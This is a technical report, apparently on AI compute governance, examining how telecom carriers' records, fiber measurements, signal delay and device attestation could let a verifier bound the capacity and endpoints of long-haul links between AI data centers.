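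The space and power a customer uses in a carrier's amplifier huts are only rough evidence of capacity, because an amplifier boosts every channel on a strand at once, whatever its data rate. They can help a verifier estimate how many fiber pairs are lit, but they reveal very little about how much data those pairs carry. Even for that estimate, the verifier would have to know how many pairs the customer's model of amplifier serves per rack. This evidence is unavailable on links short enough to need no huts, or where the customer has built its own.

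The carrier could also examine the fiber directly. Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2024) note in *Chaotic Encryption for 10-Gb Ethernet Optical Links* that simple coupling devices can pick up a fiber's signal without noticeably disturbing it. A technician with such a device could tell whether a leased strand carries light and, with the right instrument, count the channels. But that amounts to tapping the customer's line, which goes well beyond checking the carrier's own records.

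| Service | Contracted capacity | Lit capacity | Potential capacity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength service, or managed network run by the carrier | Known, in Gb/s | Known from the carrier's own transponders | Known from the carrier's own line system | Countable where the customer's signal enters, with some exceptions |
| Spectrum service, or hybrid managed network | Known, in GHz | Only a range, from the width in use | Calculable from the width and the quality of the line | Not visible |
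| Dark fiber | Known, in strands | Not visible; hut space may hint at the number of lit pairs | Calculable from the strands and the route, assuming the best equipment | Not visible |

### Why a busy line and an idle one look the same

A lit channel normally runs at its full rate however little data it carries. The receiver recovers its timing from the incoming bits, so the stream can't stop. When a switch has nothing to send, its Ethernet port fills the gap with idle characters, and the transponder sends these on like any other bits. Someone who measures only the light on an 800-gigabit channel therefore can't tell whether it is full or empty.

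A device that decodes the signal can work out how much of the time a port is busy, because the port fills gaps between packets with idle characters. In 10-gigabit Ethernet, as Pérez-Resa and colleagues describe it, the sender packs the stream into 64-bit blocks and puts a two-bit header in front of each. The header is 01 if the block contains only data and 10 if it contains control characters, which include idle characters and the markers for the start and end of a packet. Faster Ethernet ports arrange the blocks differently but also fill gaps with idle characters.

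Whether a carrier could do this counting depends on who owns the transponders. On a wavelength service, the customer's Ethernet signal enters the carrier's own equipment, which could count packets if it decodes the blocks and the carrier has turned counting on. On a spectrum service or dark fiber, the Ethernet signal enters the customer's transponder, and the carrier receives only the light that transponder sends out.

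Encryption does not always hide how much data a link carries. MACsec, which Meta uses between its regions, encrypts the packets but not the idle characters between them. A carrier that counted at the customer's port could still report how much data Meta sent, though not what it was. Encrypting the whole stream would hide the volume too. Pérez-Resa and colleagues built a system that does this without any loss of speed. It combines each 64-bit block with pseudorandom bits and scrambles the header, so that an idle block looks like a data block. *Chaotic Encryption Applied to Optical Ethernet in Industrial Control Systems* (2024) tests a similar method with bursts of a million packets sent at between 10% and 98% of the maximum rate. The encrypted signal looked equally random with and without traffic.

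The first of these systems ran at 10 gigabits per second in a laboratory, far slower than an 800-gigabit channel between data centers. An operator could get much the same effect with ordinary equipment by sending meaningless packets whenever the link was idle. These packets could raise the carrier's count but not lower it, so on a wavelength service with MACsec, a low count is better evidence than a high one. If the carrier counts 1% use over a month, the two sites didn't exchange more than that over this link, whereas 95% use could be gradients, backups or padding.

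### The most one fiber can carry

A carrier that can't see the lit capacity can still help a verifier calculate an upper limit on it. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a channel with random noise can carry data without errors only up to a certain rate, whatever equipment is at its ends. For a channel of bandwidth *B*, the limit is *B* log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, or signal power divided by noise power.

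Shannon's formula assumes that the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Light in a fiber meets this condition well enough. According to *Lifecycle Management of Optical Networks with Dynamic-Updating Digital Twin* (2025), engineers can treat the noise from the amplifiers, from distortion in the glass and from the transponders as separate Gaussian disturbances that add up at the receiver. Light also has two polarizations, each of which carries its own data, so the limit doubles:

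C = 2*B* log₂(1 + SNR)

Suppose a line has 4.8 THz of usable spectrum and an SNR of 15 dB, which is a ratio of about 31.6. Log₂(1 + 31.6) is about 5.03, and multiplying that by 2 and by 4.8 THz gives about 48 terabits per second in each direction on one fiber pair.

Epoch AI assumes slightly more, 51.2 terabits per pair. If its 64 channels share 4.8 THz, each must carry 800 gigabits per second in 75 GHz, which requires an SNR of at least 16 dB even with perfect equipment. That is slightly too much for the 15 dB line, so Epoch AI's figure needs a route with less noise or more spectrum. The difference hardly affects Epoch AI's total, since a 6-petabit link takes 117 pairs at 51.2 terabits each and 124 at 48, and Epoch AI rounds to 120.

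Doubling the SNR from 15 to 18 dB raises the limit by a fifth, from 48 to about 58 terabits per second, while doubling the spectrum doubles the limit. Transponder makers therefore have less and less to gain from better signal processing alone, and much more to gain from using another range of colors.

Most long-haul systems use the C-band, the wavelengths at which erbium amplifiers work best. Newer ones also use the adjacent L-band, which has slightly longer wavelengths. With 4.8 THz in each band and the same 15 dB, one pair would carry about 97 terabits per second, and Epoch AI's link would need about 62 pairs instead of 124. Aureon's North Dakota route uses both bands. Its initial 100 terabits is close to the formula's limit for a single pair at 15 dB, while the planned 400 terabits would take at least four or five such pairs.

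The second band gives somewhat less than double the capacity, because channels with shorter wavelengths lose power to those with longer ones as they travel through the fiber (stimulated Raman scattering). The second band usually also needs its own amplifiers, so a carrier that rents out hut space might notice when a customer adds the band.

A verifier who assumes 4.8 THz when the operator has lit 9.6 THz will underestimate capacity by about a factor of two, a much bigger error than any likely mistake in the SNR would cause. To calculate an upper limit, the verifier should assume both bands are in use unless the carrier controls the line system and can state that only one is.

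### Estimating the signal-to-noise ratio

The verifier also needs a value for the SNR. The carrier may not know the SNR on a leased pair, but its records contain most of what determines it.

Every amplifier along the route adds noise, and the noise from each span (the stretch of fiber between two amplifiers) adds to the noise from the spans before it. *GN Model Physical Layer*, the documentation of a network simulator, gives the rule for a path of several links: 1/SNR for the path is the sum of 1/SNR for each link, plus a term for the noise that the optical switches add. The same sum works span by span, so ten equal spans have a tenth of the SNR of one, which is 10 dB less.

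An operator can't get around this by turning up its lasers. If the light in a fiber is strong enough, the channels start to distort one another, and this distortion behaves like additional noise. It grows with the cube of the launch power, the power sent into each span. Write *P* for the launch power, *A* for the amplifier noise and *kP*³ for the distortion, where *k* depends on the fiber. Then

SNR = *P* / (*A* + *kP*³)

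Raising *P* improves the SNR at low power, because the amplifier noise *A* stays the same, but reduces it at high power, where the distortion *kP*³ dominates. The SNR is highest when *kP*³ is half of *A*, and Kaeval and colleagues use this condition to tell whether a link runs at its best power. The total noise is then 1.5 times *A*, so a verifier who knows *A* can calculate the best SNR the line allows without knowing what power the operator has chosen.

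Typical textbook values are a loss of 0.2 dB per kilometer in standard fiber, huts 100 km apart, and a noise figure of 5 dB, which is a common measure of how much noise an amplifier adds. With these values, each amplifier adds about 40 nanowatts of noise per gigahertz of spectrum. The best launch power is roughly 20 microwatts per gigahertz, or 500 times the noise of one amplifier. After ten spans, the signal is 50 times the accumulated amplifier noise, and distortion lowers this ratio to 33, or about 15 dB. The 48-terabit example therefore describes a route of about 1,000 km. The same calculation for the 300 km example, which has three spans, gives about 20 dB and a limit of 65 terabits per second per pair in one band.

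The Gaussian-noise model treats distortion as Gaussian noise, and the open-source program GNPy applies it to whole networks. The user enters the length and type of each span, the gain and noise figure of each amplifier, and the channel powers, and the program calculates the SNR at the far end. Operators, equipment makers and researchers use GNPy for planning, and it can handle several bands, according to *What's New in GNPy Release 2.14* from the Telecom Infra Project, the industry group that maintains it. Because anyone can run GNPy, a carrier and a foreign verifier could feed it the same data and compare results. A carrier's own planning software may be more accurate, but the verifier would have to trust it.

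*Adaptive E2E Monitoring Path Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GNPy is accurate to within 1 dB. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, a 1 dB error changes the calculated limit by about 3 terabits per second, or 6 to 7%, which would rarely matter to a verifier.

The direction of the error matters more. GNPy's model is designed to be conservative rather than exact, according to its documentation. *Experimental Demonstration of Partially Disaggregated Optical Network Control* (2022) compared the program's predictions, between 17.6 and 24 dB, with measurements on a test network and found them conservative in every case. That suits a network planner, who loses money if a link performs worse than predicted. But a verifier who wants to know the most a link could carry would get too low a ceiling from such a prediction. The simplest remedy is to add a decibel or two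 to GNPy's result before applying Shannon's formula.

The verifier will also be missing some inputs. On dark fiber, the carrier knows the fiber's length and type and the position of its huts, but the customer chooses the amplifiers, so the verifier would have to assume good ones. The verifier should also leave out transponder noise, because the customer can replace the transponders. On a spectrum service, the carrier knows all the details of the line but often withholds them, and not only for fear of attackers. Kaeval and colleagues write that span lengths "could reveal the achievable capacity and latency" of the route, which a verifier also wants to find out.

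An inspector with access to the ends of a link could measure the SNR instead. Kaeval and colleagues did this with a transponder whose error rate they already knew at different noise levels. They sent its signal down a link, read the error rate at the other end and converted it to an SNR. By averaging over several signal formats, they predicted which settings would work, to within 0.05 dB on a modern long-haul network and 0.32 dB on an older regional one. Testing a slot 100 GHz wide could take up to an hour.

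Their measurements also show that actual equipment can fall far short of the ceiling. On a link of 1,792 km, each 75 GHz of a spectrum slot could carry 300 gigabits per second. At that density, the full 4.8 THz would carry 19 terabits per second, less than half of the 48 in the worked example. The route was longer than the one in the example, and the transponders were several years older than those now on sale. On the regional network, old filters had narrowed the usable part of a nominal 100 GHz slot to less than 50 GHz. A verifier who calculated from the carrier's contract alone would have overestimated the capacity of both slots.

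An overestimate of a link's capacity is harmless for some purposes. If a verifier only needs to know whether the capacity is below a threshold, an upper bound below that threshold is enough.

But a measurement like this holds only for the network's configuration and load at the time of the test. Kaeval and colleagues also kept their signals below the permitted power to protect live customers, so their tests don't show what the network could carry at full power. The problem is larger on dark fiber, where the operator may later install better amplifiers. Unlike a measurement, the calculated ceiling allows for such upgrades.

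### What the ceiling settles

If an operator on leased dark fiber replaces its 400-gigabit modules with 800-gigabit ones, the lit capacity may double. The carrier will probably notice nothing, even in its huts, because the same amplifiers take up the same space and draw about the same power.

Physics limits this upgrade more than the carrier does. In a channel 75 GHz wide, 400 gigabits per second needs an SNR of at least 7 dB, and 800 gigabits needs at least 16. The upgrade could work on the 300 km route, where the SNR is about 20 dB, if the modules came close enough to the theoretical limit. It couldn't work on the 1,000 km route without wider channels, and fewer of those would fit into the same band. A verifier that had calculated the ceiling at the start would have allowed for the upgrade. The new capacity would exceed its estimate only if it had recorded the lit capacity or taken the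 operator's word.

A ceiling can also be high enough to cause concern about a link that nobody uses. A carrier that leases out 12 fiber pairs can state that number whether or not any of them is lit. At Epoch AI's 51.2 terabits per second per pair, they could carry about 0.6 petabits per second, or about 1.2 with two bands. These totals are between a tenth and a fifth of what Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model needs, so the carrier's count is good evidence that the operator can't train that model over this lease in the way Epoch AI describes. But the two-band total would be just about enough if the operator accepted a full second for each exchange instead of a quarter of a second.

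The number of strands is of little use for judging smaller models. The DeepSeek-R1 example needed 1.1 terabits per second, and a single fiber pair could carry more than 40 times that. Since no operator leases less than a strand, any dark fiber lease has enough potential capacity for a training run of that size. A single pair's potential capacity is also about 2,000 times the 25 gigabits per second in the MIRI draft treaty. Under limits this low, a verifier would mainly need to learn from the carrier that a lease exists.

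A statement of capacity cannot show whether an operator is respecting a limit on traffic, even if the carrier certifies the exact rate of every wavelength between two sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed capping traffic between machines at 1 megabyte per second. A single 400-gigabit wavelength, the smallest unit in Midco's order, can carry 50,000 times as much.

The carrier's counter at the customer's port could help here, though only on a wavelength service. The carrier would have to report bytes, not utilization rounded to whole percentages. A flow at the cap of 1 megabyte per second uses 0.002% of a 400-gigabit link, so the rounded figure would be zero even if the operator exceeded the cap a hundredfold. A verifier still could not apply the cap to the link as a whole, because the cap is meant for individual machines, and two data centers exchange far more than that in ordinary backups.

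## How a carrier can say where a link ends

A capacity figure means little until the verifier knows which two places the link joins. "Where the link ends" can mean the demarcation point, the building around it, the cluster of chips that sends and receives the data, or the company that uses the link.

A carrier's records mostly describe the panel and the building where a link ends, while rules on AI computing mostly concern the cluster and the company. The carrier may not know which company uses the link. A reseller, for instance, may have ordered it for a company the carrier has never dealt with.

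### What the paperwork establishes

Carriers often deliver links to colocation buildings, where many companies rent space for their equipment. The cable comes in at the carrier's own panel, and the customer's equipment sits in a locked cage elsewhere in the building. A short cable called a cross-connect has to join the two. The building's staff need the carrier's permission to plug anything into its panel, so the carrier gives the customer a letter of authorization. According to *Cross Connect Frequently Asked Questions* by PacketFabric, which sells connections between data centers, the letter gives the staff that permission, the exact location of the port, and the type of cable to use.

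Charter Communications' *Letter of Agency / Circuit Facility Assignment*, a blank form from an American cable company, has spaces for the building's address and for the floor, cage, rack, patch panel and ports. A completed copy would identify the demarcation point down to the port, unless the carrier chose "first available" instead of specifying one. The form has no space for what the customer will attach, and the authority it grants covers only installing, rearranging or removing the service.

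Equinix, which runs colocation buildings, handles these letters online. Its *Request a Digital Letter of Authorization* lets the customer ask for access to one port, one patch panel or an entire cage, and a letter for an entire cage doesn't specify a port. Its *Create a Digital Letter of Authorization (DiLOA)* requires an expiry date within 100 days. A letter therefore shows that someone had permission to connect during a certain period, but not that they did so or that the connection is still there. A missing letter also proves little, because customers can order a cross-connect without one, according to Equinix's *Order Cross Connects with a Letter of Authorization (LOA)*.

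The record of the cross-connect is better evidence, because the building's operator charges for it every month. But the carrier may not have this record. Lumen's *Third‑party cross connect* explains that Lumen does not order, maintain or bill for cross-connects in other companies' buildings, and cannot have one removed because it is not the customer. Lumen does know that its port is in use, because it can't resell the port until someone removes the cable.

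| Document | Who has it | Demarcation point | Building | Cluster | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service order | Carrier | Sometimes | Yes | No | The one that ordered, possibly a reseller |
| Letter of authorization | Carrier, customer, building operator | Yes, unless it covers a whole cage | Yes | No | The one with permission to connect |
| Cross-connect record | Building operator | Yes, on both sides | Yes | No | The two parties to the connection |

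If the carrier delivers a link directly into a data center that an AI company owns, no separate building operator is involved. The company's own staff run the cable onward from the panel, and only the company has a record of where it goes.

### Measuring a strand from one end

Because records can be wrong or out of date, carriers also test the strands. They usually use an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which sends a short laser pulse into one end of a strand and records the light that comes back. Glass scatters a little light backward at every point, and connectors reflect much more. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so an echo that arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse has made a round trip of about 20 km, from a point about 10 km away.

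The instrument plots the returning light against distance. Plain fiber appears as a steady downward slope, a splice as a drop, and a connector as a drop with a spike, according to the Fiber Optic Association's guide *Optical Time Domain Reflectometer (OTDR)*. *Bichromatic Quantum Teleportation of Weak Coherent Polarization States on a Metropolitan Fiber* (2026) includes such a trace for a 30 km fiber already in the ground, with visible steps at its connectors, splices and patch panels. A carrier could compare a trace like this with its splice records. If the steps and the end of the fiber appear at the recorded distances, the fiber very probably follows the recorded route.

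The trace gives the length of the fiber, and a cable contains about 1% more fiber than its own length, so 80 km of fiber means roughly 79 km of cable, which rarely runs straight. A longer pulse returns more light and so reaches further, but it shows less detail. A one-microsecond pulse is 200 m long in the glass, and two connectors less than about 100 m apart merge into one event. According to FOA, a good splice can be too small to see. If someone neatly spliced an extra 5 km onto the end of a strand, the joint might be invisible, but the strand would measure 5 km longer than it did when the carrier installed it. The carrier would notice only if it had kept the original trace.

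Amplifiers limit the method much more. They contain isolators, which let light through in only one direction, so no echo from beyond an amplifier gets back to the instrument. On a 300 km route with huts every 100 km, a carrier has to take three traces, two of them from inside the huts. FOA's *Coherent OTDRs* describes how operators of undersea cables avoid this. Each amplifier passes a fraction of its light into the fiber that runs the other way, which returns the echo to shore, and the instrument shows the whole cable as a series of traces. This works only if the amplifiers have a return path, and on leased dark fiber the customer chooses the amplifiers.

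Traces are also easy to fake. FOA's *Fake OTDR Traces?* (2023) describes a technician who suspected that the test files received for several links were not real measurements. Specialists at the instrument maker Viavi agreed that a simulator had produced them. The noise was too regular, the distances were whole kilometers, the number of pulses was the same round figure from both ends, and the files were too large. A more careful forger could have avoided all of these errors, so a verifier should attend the test or repeat it on some of the strands rather than accept a file.

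A newer method works past the amplifiers. Light in a fiber slightly distorts its own phase at every point, and more so where the signal is strong. As the signal travels, dispersion (different colors moving at slightly different speeds) keeps changing its shape, so distortion from kilometer 20 arrives with a different pattern than distortion from kilometer 120. A receiver that captures the signal can use these differences to calculate how strong the light was all along the route. *Optical Link Tomography* (Sasai, Borraccini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 163 km of installed fiber around Duke University, in three spans, using a commercial 800-gigabit transponder while four other channels carried data. The calculated signal strengths showed where the amplifiers were and agreed with reflectometer traces, including on a 1.5 dB loss at one point in the third span.

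A verifier could therefore count the spans on a link and estimate the length of each from one end. But the calculation uses the raw signal inside the receiving transponder, and the customer owns that transponder on dark fiber and on a spectrum service. The calculation also needs the length of the link, or of its spans, to place events accurately.

A cruder check needs only the path's total dispersion, which coherent receivers already report. The fibers in the Duke test had about 17.5 picoseconds of dispersion per nanometer of wavelength for each kilometer. On similar fiber, a reading of 5,250 picoseconds per nanometer would suggest a 300 km path, regardless of how many amplifiers it passes through. Other fiber types disperse light much less, so the carrier would have to say which type the route uses.

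### Port names carried in the signal

Length alone doesn't identify the port at the far end, but on many wavelength services the signal includes that information. Transponders pack the customer's data into frames with some extra bytes for the network's own use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecom standards, defines this frame in its G.709 standard. ITU's *5G Basics*, which reprints the text, describes a 64-byte "trail trace identifier" among these extra bytes. Fifteen characters name the source port, fifteen name the destination, and the carrier can use the last 32 bytes as it likes. Each frame holds one byte of the identifier, so the receiver needs 64 frames to read all of it.

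The carrier enters the name it expects to receive at each end, and the equipment can raise an alarm if a different one arrives. If a technician moves a cable to the wrong port, or a remote change to an optical switch sends a channel to another city, the names no longer match. For a carrier that runs its own transponders, matching names are good evidence of which two of its ports are connected at a given moment.

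However, the names are only text that someone typed in, and nothing in the identifier stops two devices from using the same name. A verifier still has to rely on the carrier's inventory to find out which building a port is in. On dark fiber and spectrum services, the customer's transponders write the names, so the names are only the customer's claim. Some plug-in modules for links between data centers use a simpler frame without these fields.

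### What delay can rule out

A verifier who trusts neither the names nor the inventory can time a signal to the far end and back. The G.709 frame has a bit for this, which one end flips and the other end returns. The signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so each microsecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 m of fiber, and the round trip on a 1,100 km route takes about 11 milliseconds.

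An operator can add delay with a coil of fiber or a memory buffer, but cannot make light travel faster. A measured delay therefore gives a maximum distance but no minimum. The maximum depends on what the light travels through. In hollow-core fiber, light moves through air or gas inside a glass structure and needs only about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer, nearly the same as in a vacuum. A link with a round trip of 11 milliseconds could then be about 1,650 km long, 50% longer than in ordinary fiber.

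Hollow-core fiber is still rare, but *Quantum teleportation over a field-deployed hollow-core fibre network* (2026) describes an experiment on such links outside the laboratory. A verifier should therefore allow 150 m per microsecond of round-trip time, rather than 100, unless it knows the whole path is ordinary glass. Hollow fiber also sends back much less light than solid glass, so standard reflectometers work less well on it.

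TelecomDrive's *Zayo Levels Up Its AI-Ready Infrastructure with New Routes* describes a 198 km (123-mile) dark fiber route that Zayo is building between Phoenix and Tucson. Suppose an operator leases a fiber pair on this route and declares that its link ends in Tucson. If a signal sent from Phoenix to the far end returns in 2 milliseconds, the far end is at most 200 km away through glass fiber, or 300 km through hollow-core fiber. The verifier can rule out El Paso, which is about 560 km from Phoenix in a straight line, because the round trip would take at least 3.7 milliseconds even at the speed of light. It cannot rule out a site in Phoenix that adds delay, or a building on the other side of Tucson.

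The limit can be very loose. NVIDIA's 21-millisecond round trip between data centers 1,000 km apart would be consistent with 2,100 km of ordinary fiber.

Delay gives a more precise estimate of where a link ends when the verifier combines it with the carrier's measurements. If a carrier has measured 300 km of fiber between its two panels, light should make the round trip in 3.00 milliseconds. If the customer's equipment measures 3.06, the extra 60 microseconds could account for at most 6 km of ordinary fiber beyond the panels, or 9 km of hollow-core. Equipment may cause much of that extra delay, since Epoch AI puts the delay of a data center switch at about 28 microseconds, equivalent to 2.8 km of fiber. The carrier also has to give the length of the fiber, not the cable, because the 1% difference would amount to 3 km on this route.

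This assumes that the answering device is the one the verifier cares about. An operator could put a small device in Tucson to answer the timing signal and send the data on to El Paso. A random number in each signal would stop the device from answering early, but wouldn't show what the device is or whether the data goes any further. To show both, the reply would have to come from equipment that can prove its identity and also handles the traffic.

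### Recognizing a fiber by its pattern

Manufacturing leaves small, random irregularities in every fiber, so no two fibers scatter light in quite the same way. Several research groups have tried to use the pattern of the returning light as a fingerprint.

Smirnov, Yarovikov and colleagues (2023), in *An Optical-Fiber-Based Key for Remote Authentication of Users and Optical Fiber Lines*, identified sections of fiber with an ordinary commercial reflectometer and a 50 km spool of standard telecom fiber. They subtracted the steady downward slope from each trace and compared what was left. For 104 sections, each 1 km long and up to 27 km from the instrument, the average difference between two readings was 0.11 for the same section and 0.44 for different ones. They suggest treating anything below 0.25 as a match. From the spread they report for different sections, roughly one unrelated section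 in 200 would pass this test by chance, so a verifier would want to compare several sections of each strand. They also read one 400 m section, 20 km away, on two days a week apart. Any two of those readings correlated above 0.80, whereas readings of two different sections in an earlier test correlated at 0.26 or less.

The test lasted only a week, with the fiber on a spool throughout, whereas a lease might last 20 years. Smirnov and colleagues leave the effect of outside conditions to later work. Repairs would also matter, because a replacement piece of cable has a different pattern from the damaged one.

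Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues (2023), in *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions*, propose that an operator store the patterns of all its fibers, ideally before installing them, and check them regularly. They used a different instrument that picks up much finer detail, and combined the patterns of two joined fibers into one identity for the path. Their procedure recognized all 200 stored identities and rejected 25 false ones. This was a mild test because they generated the false identities at random, whereas a real attacker would try to imitate a genuine one. They write that readings become very noisy or impossible on paths longer than about 50 km, and that isolators in the amplifiers prevent any reading across several spans.

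On a long-haul link, someone would therefore have to read the last few kilometers from the far end, inside the building where the link is supposed to end. The method would be more useful to an inspector than to a distant verifier. An inspector with the carrier's stored pattern could check that the strand at the panel is the one the carrier leased out, and not another that the operator connected for the visit, though the pattern doesn't show where the strand is.

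*Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification* (Civelli, Secondini and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the reader into the transponder. The transponder would briefly pause the data and identify the unit at the other end by the short piece of fiber attached to that unit. The isolators in ordinary amplifiers would prevent this, but it might suit the unamplified links of under 150 km that Meta describes.

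### Shared buildings, several carriers and resellers

Suppose an operator leases dark fiber from a carrier to reach a colocation building, then continues on 20 km of its own fiber to a data center. The carrier can truthfully state that the link ends in the colocation building, and its letter of authorization, reflectometer traces and splice records will all support this. The colocation provider's cross-connect record traces the link a little further, to the operator's cage. If the operator's own fiber also enters the building at a panel, a second cross-connect may join that panel to the cage. A verifier should therefore ask for records of every connection to the cage, not just the one to the carrier. The extra 20 km adds 200 microseconds to the round trip, but a timing test would reveal this only if a device in the data center answers. If the transponder in the cage answers, the link seems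 to end there.

A route can also pass through several carriers. One carrier might run from the first data center to a colocation building, another from there to a second colocation building, and a third on to the other data center. The middle carrier would report a link between two buildings that contain no AI chips, and the other two could each name only one of the data centers. If one carrier had sold the whole route and rented the segments it didn't own, its order would list both ends. But if the operator bought each segment separately and joined them with its own cross-connects, only the operator would know the whole route.

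Technical monitoring crosses these boundaries only partly. OIF's *Guidelines for Application of OTN TCM* (2019), from an industry group for optical networking, describes the G.709 frame's separate monitoring fields for a single section, for the whole path, and for up to six levels of segments in between. Each carrier can monitor its own segment using its own port names, while the identifier for the whole path passes through unchanged. A carrier in the middle that processes these frames could read the names of the two outermost ports. If each carrier instead receives plain Ethernet and packs it into new frames, the outer names never reach the carrier in the middle. Sasai and colleagues observe that, because of security concerns, network operators and their customers see very little of a route beyond their own part.

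Resale hides which company uses a link, but not where the link ends. When a carrier sells a link to a reseller, its order and invoices name the reseller, and the AI company may not appear anywhere. Carriers do record some of these arrangements, because they need to know who may give instructions about a port. CenturyLink, a brand of Lumen, requires a letter if the company that orders a service is not the one that pays for it, or if the port belongs to a different customer under a lease. AT&T's *Letter of Agency* lists fields on the order form for the date of the lease and the name of the person who signed it for the owner. These fields identify the neighboring party in the chain of sales, so with two resellers in a row, the carrier may have no record of the company at the end.

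The delivery address often helps, because the carrier knows it regardless of who paid for the link. If a verifier gives carriers the addresses of buildings that AI companies own, they would find resold links that a list of company names alone would miss. In a colocation building, hundreds of customers can share one address, so the verifier would also need the cage number from the letter or the cross-connect record.

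Records from every segment of a link could together show where both ends are, even when no single carrier knows. Suppose the two data centers are 300 km apart, and one carrier covers 180 km to a colocation building while another covers the remaining 120 km. The first carrier's letter names one port in that building, the second carrier's letter names another, and the building operator's record shows a cable between the two ports, which completes the path between the data centers.

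The lengths can then be checked against the measured delay. Fiber spans of 180 km and 120 km should give a total round trip of 3.0 milliseconds. If the operator's transponders measure 3.4, either something is adding delay or up to 40 km of ordinary fiber is missing from the records. Such a comparison could also reveal gaps in the records, such as a port that one carrier lists as occupied but whose other end nobody has recorded.

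Carriers and building operators would need to name ports in the same way and keep dated records of each connection, because a letter that lapses within 100 days doesn't show what the cable connected two years later. They would still have no record of fiber that the operator owns, so the chain of documents would stop at a cage in a particular building, which would at least give an inspector a place to start.

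## Signed evidence from transponders, routers and line systems

Contracts, splice records and letters of authorization reach a verifier through people at the carrier, who can make mistakes or lie. Some of the equipment on a link could instead sign its own reports with a key that nobody at the carrier can copy. The verifier would then depend more on the manufacturer and less on the carrier's staff, but each report would cover only what the device can detect from its position in the network.

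### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) calls this kind of checking remote attestation. Its general architecture, RFC 9334 (2023), calls the device being examined the "attester" and the information it provides "evidence". A program compares the evidence with reference values, which are the results an unmodified device should give, and a "relying party" acts on the outcome. The manufacturer usually supplies the reference values and acts as the "endorser", which signs the certificates that establish the device's identity.

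RFC 9334 calls the checking program the verifier. A regulator that asks about a link is the relying party in this scheme, so "appraiser" is a less confusing name for the program.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (RFC 9683; Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) applies the architecture to routers, switches and firewalls. It describes a network operator that runs the appraiser on its own management station to check its own devices. If a carrier did this and passed on the result, the regulator would again be taking the carrier's word.

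The regulator would have to run the appraiser itself and challenge the devices through the carrier's management network. It wouldn't have to trust the carrier to relay the replies unaltered, because a chip inside each device signs them and any change would invalidate the signature. But carriers may refuse to share these records. Fedorkow and colleagues note that administrators may want to keep them confidential, since they reveal software versions and could help an attacker. In that case, an auditor whom both sides accept could run the appraiser and give the regulator only the result.

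### From the factory to a signed quote

RFC 9683 requires each device to contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or an equivalent. A TPM is a small security chip that generates key pairs and never releases the private keys.

**Identity.** At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip an identity key and an attestation key, each with a certificate that contains the device's serial number. The certificates lead back to the manufacturer's root key, so anyone who trusts that root can recognize the device. The chip usually has two keys because the identity key signs any number a challenger sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a forged report. The attestation key signs only reports that the chip itself assembles.

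**Measured boot.** When the device starts, each piece of software "measures" the next one before running it, which means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The device records the hash in a log and also passes it to a register in the chip. Software can't write to the register directly. The chip takes the old value *R* and the new hash *m*, hashes the two together, and stores the result:

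*R*(new) = H(*R*(old), *m*)

Suppose an intruder has modified a router's operating system. The program that loads the system is still genuine, so it adds the modified system's hash to the register before the system starts. The intruder's code can't remove that hash later, because only a restart clears the register, and each restart repeats the measurements.

**Quote.** The appraiser sends the device a random number. The chip puts this number and the register values in a block of data called a quote, which it signs with the attestation key. Because the number is new each time, a compromised device can't reuse a quote it saved before the intrusion.

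The appraiser checks the signature, the random number and how long the reply took. Then it recomputes the register values from the log. If they match the signed ones, the log is accurate, and the appraiser can compare its entries with the manufacturer's signed reference values. If any check fails, the appraiser should not trust the device.

The procedure depends on the first piece of software, which nothing measures, so its maker has to protect it by other means. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that an insider at the manufacturer could alter software before anyone computes the reference values. A government that distrusts the country where a router was built would probably see this as the main weakness, because a router with altered software would pass every check.

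### What the quote leaves out

RFC 9683 explicitly excludes geographic location and connectivity, which are most of what a verifier wants to know about a link. It does describe a quote as grounds for trusting the same device's other statements more, since a router with genuine software is more likely to report its port speeds correctly.

A quote mainly covers the software the device started with. The document leaves continuous monitoring of running programs to other researchers, and network equipment can run for months or years without a restart. An intruder who changes a program in memory after startup might therefore escape notice, and intruders have broken into carriers' networks before. There is also no fixed delay between a change and the quote that reveals it. The IESG (2026), the IETF's steering group, asked for final comments by April 2026 on a proposed standard that would let an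 appraiser subscribe to a stream of such events instead of requesting them.

RFC 9683 also leaves out devices that the user assembles from several vendors' hardware and software. Long-haul links increasingly depend on such devices. According to the IETF's *Modelling Optical Pluggables* (2024), a draft on how to manage coherent plug-in modules, customers can now install one vendor's module in another vendor's router. The router's manufacturer can supply reference values for its own software, but the module runs software written by another company.

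The procedure also assumes an honest owner. Fedorkow and colleagues ask the owner to protect the device physically, because someone who moved a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device could make the counterfeit pass. That is reasonable when a company checks its own network for intruders. In an inspection of an AI company, the owner may be the one hiding something, and it has unlimited time alone with the equipment. Signed evidence is therefore more convincing from a wavelength service, where the carrier owns the transponders and has less reason to tamper with them.

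### Which optical equipment can sign

A router communicates with a plug-in optical module through a standard interface. The OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) includes commands for reading a module's identity certificate, sending it a hash to sign, and retrieving the signature. A supplement extends the interface to coherent modules (OIF, 2025). A router can also check which security functions a module has, so a verifier shouldn't assume that every module on sale can sign.

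These commands are better for proving identity than for proving capacity. The module signs any digest the router sends it, so an AI company that controls the router could submit the digest of a false reading and get a valid signature. TPM designers separate the identity key from the attestation key because of the same problem. CMIS also lets the router read error statistics and the module's serial number, but none of its security commands returns a signed measurement.

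Another protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) from the standards body DMTF, goes further by letting one component challenge another to establish its identity and then retrieve measurements from it, according to slides from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the company's recent network adapters and an NVLink chip as supporting SPDM, but no optical modules. Network adapters sit inside servers, far from the point where a long-haul link leaves the building.

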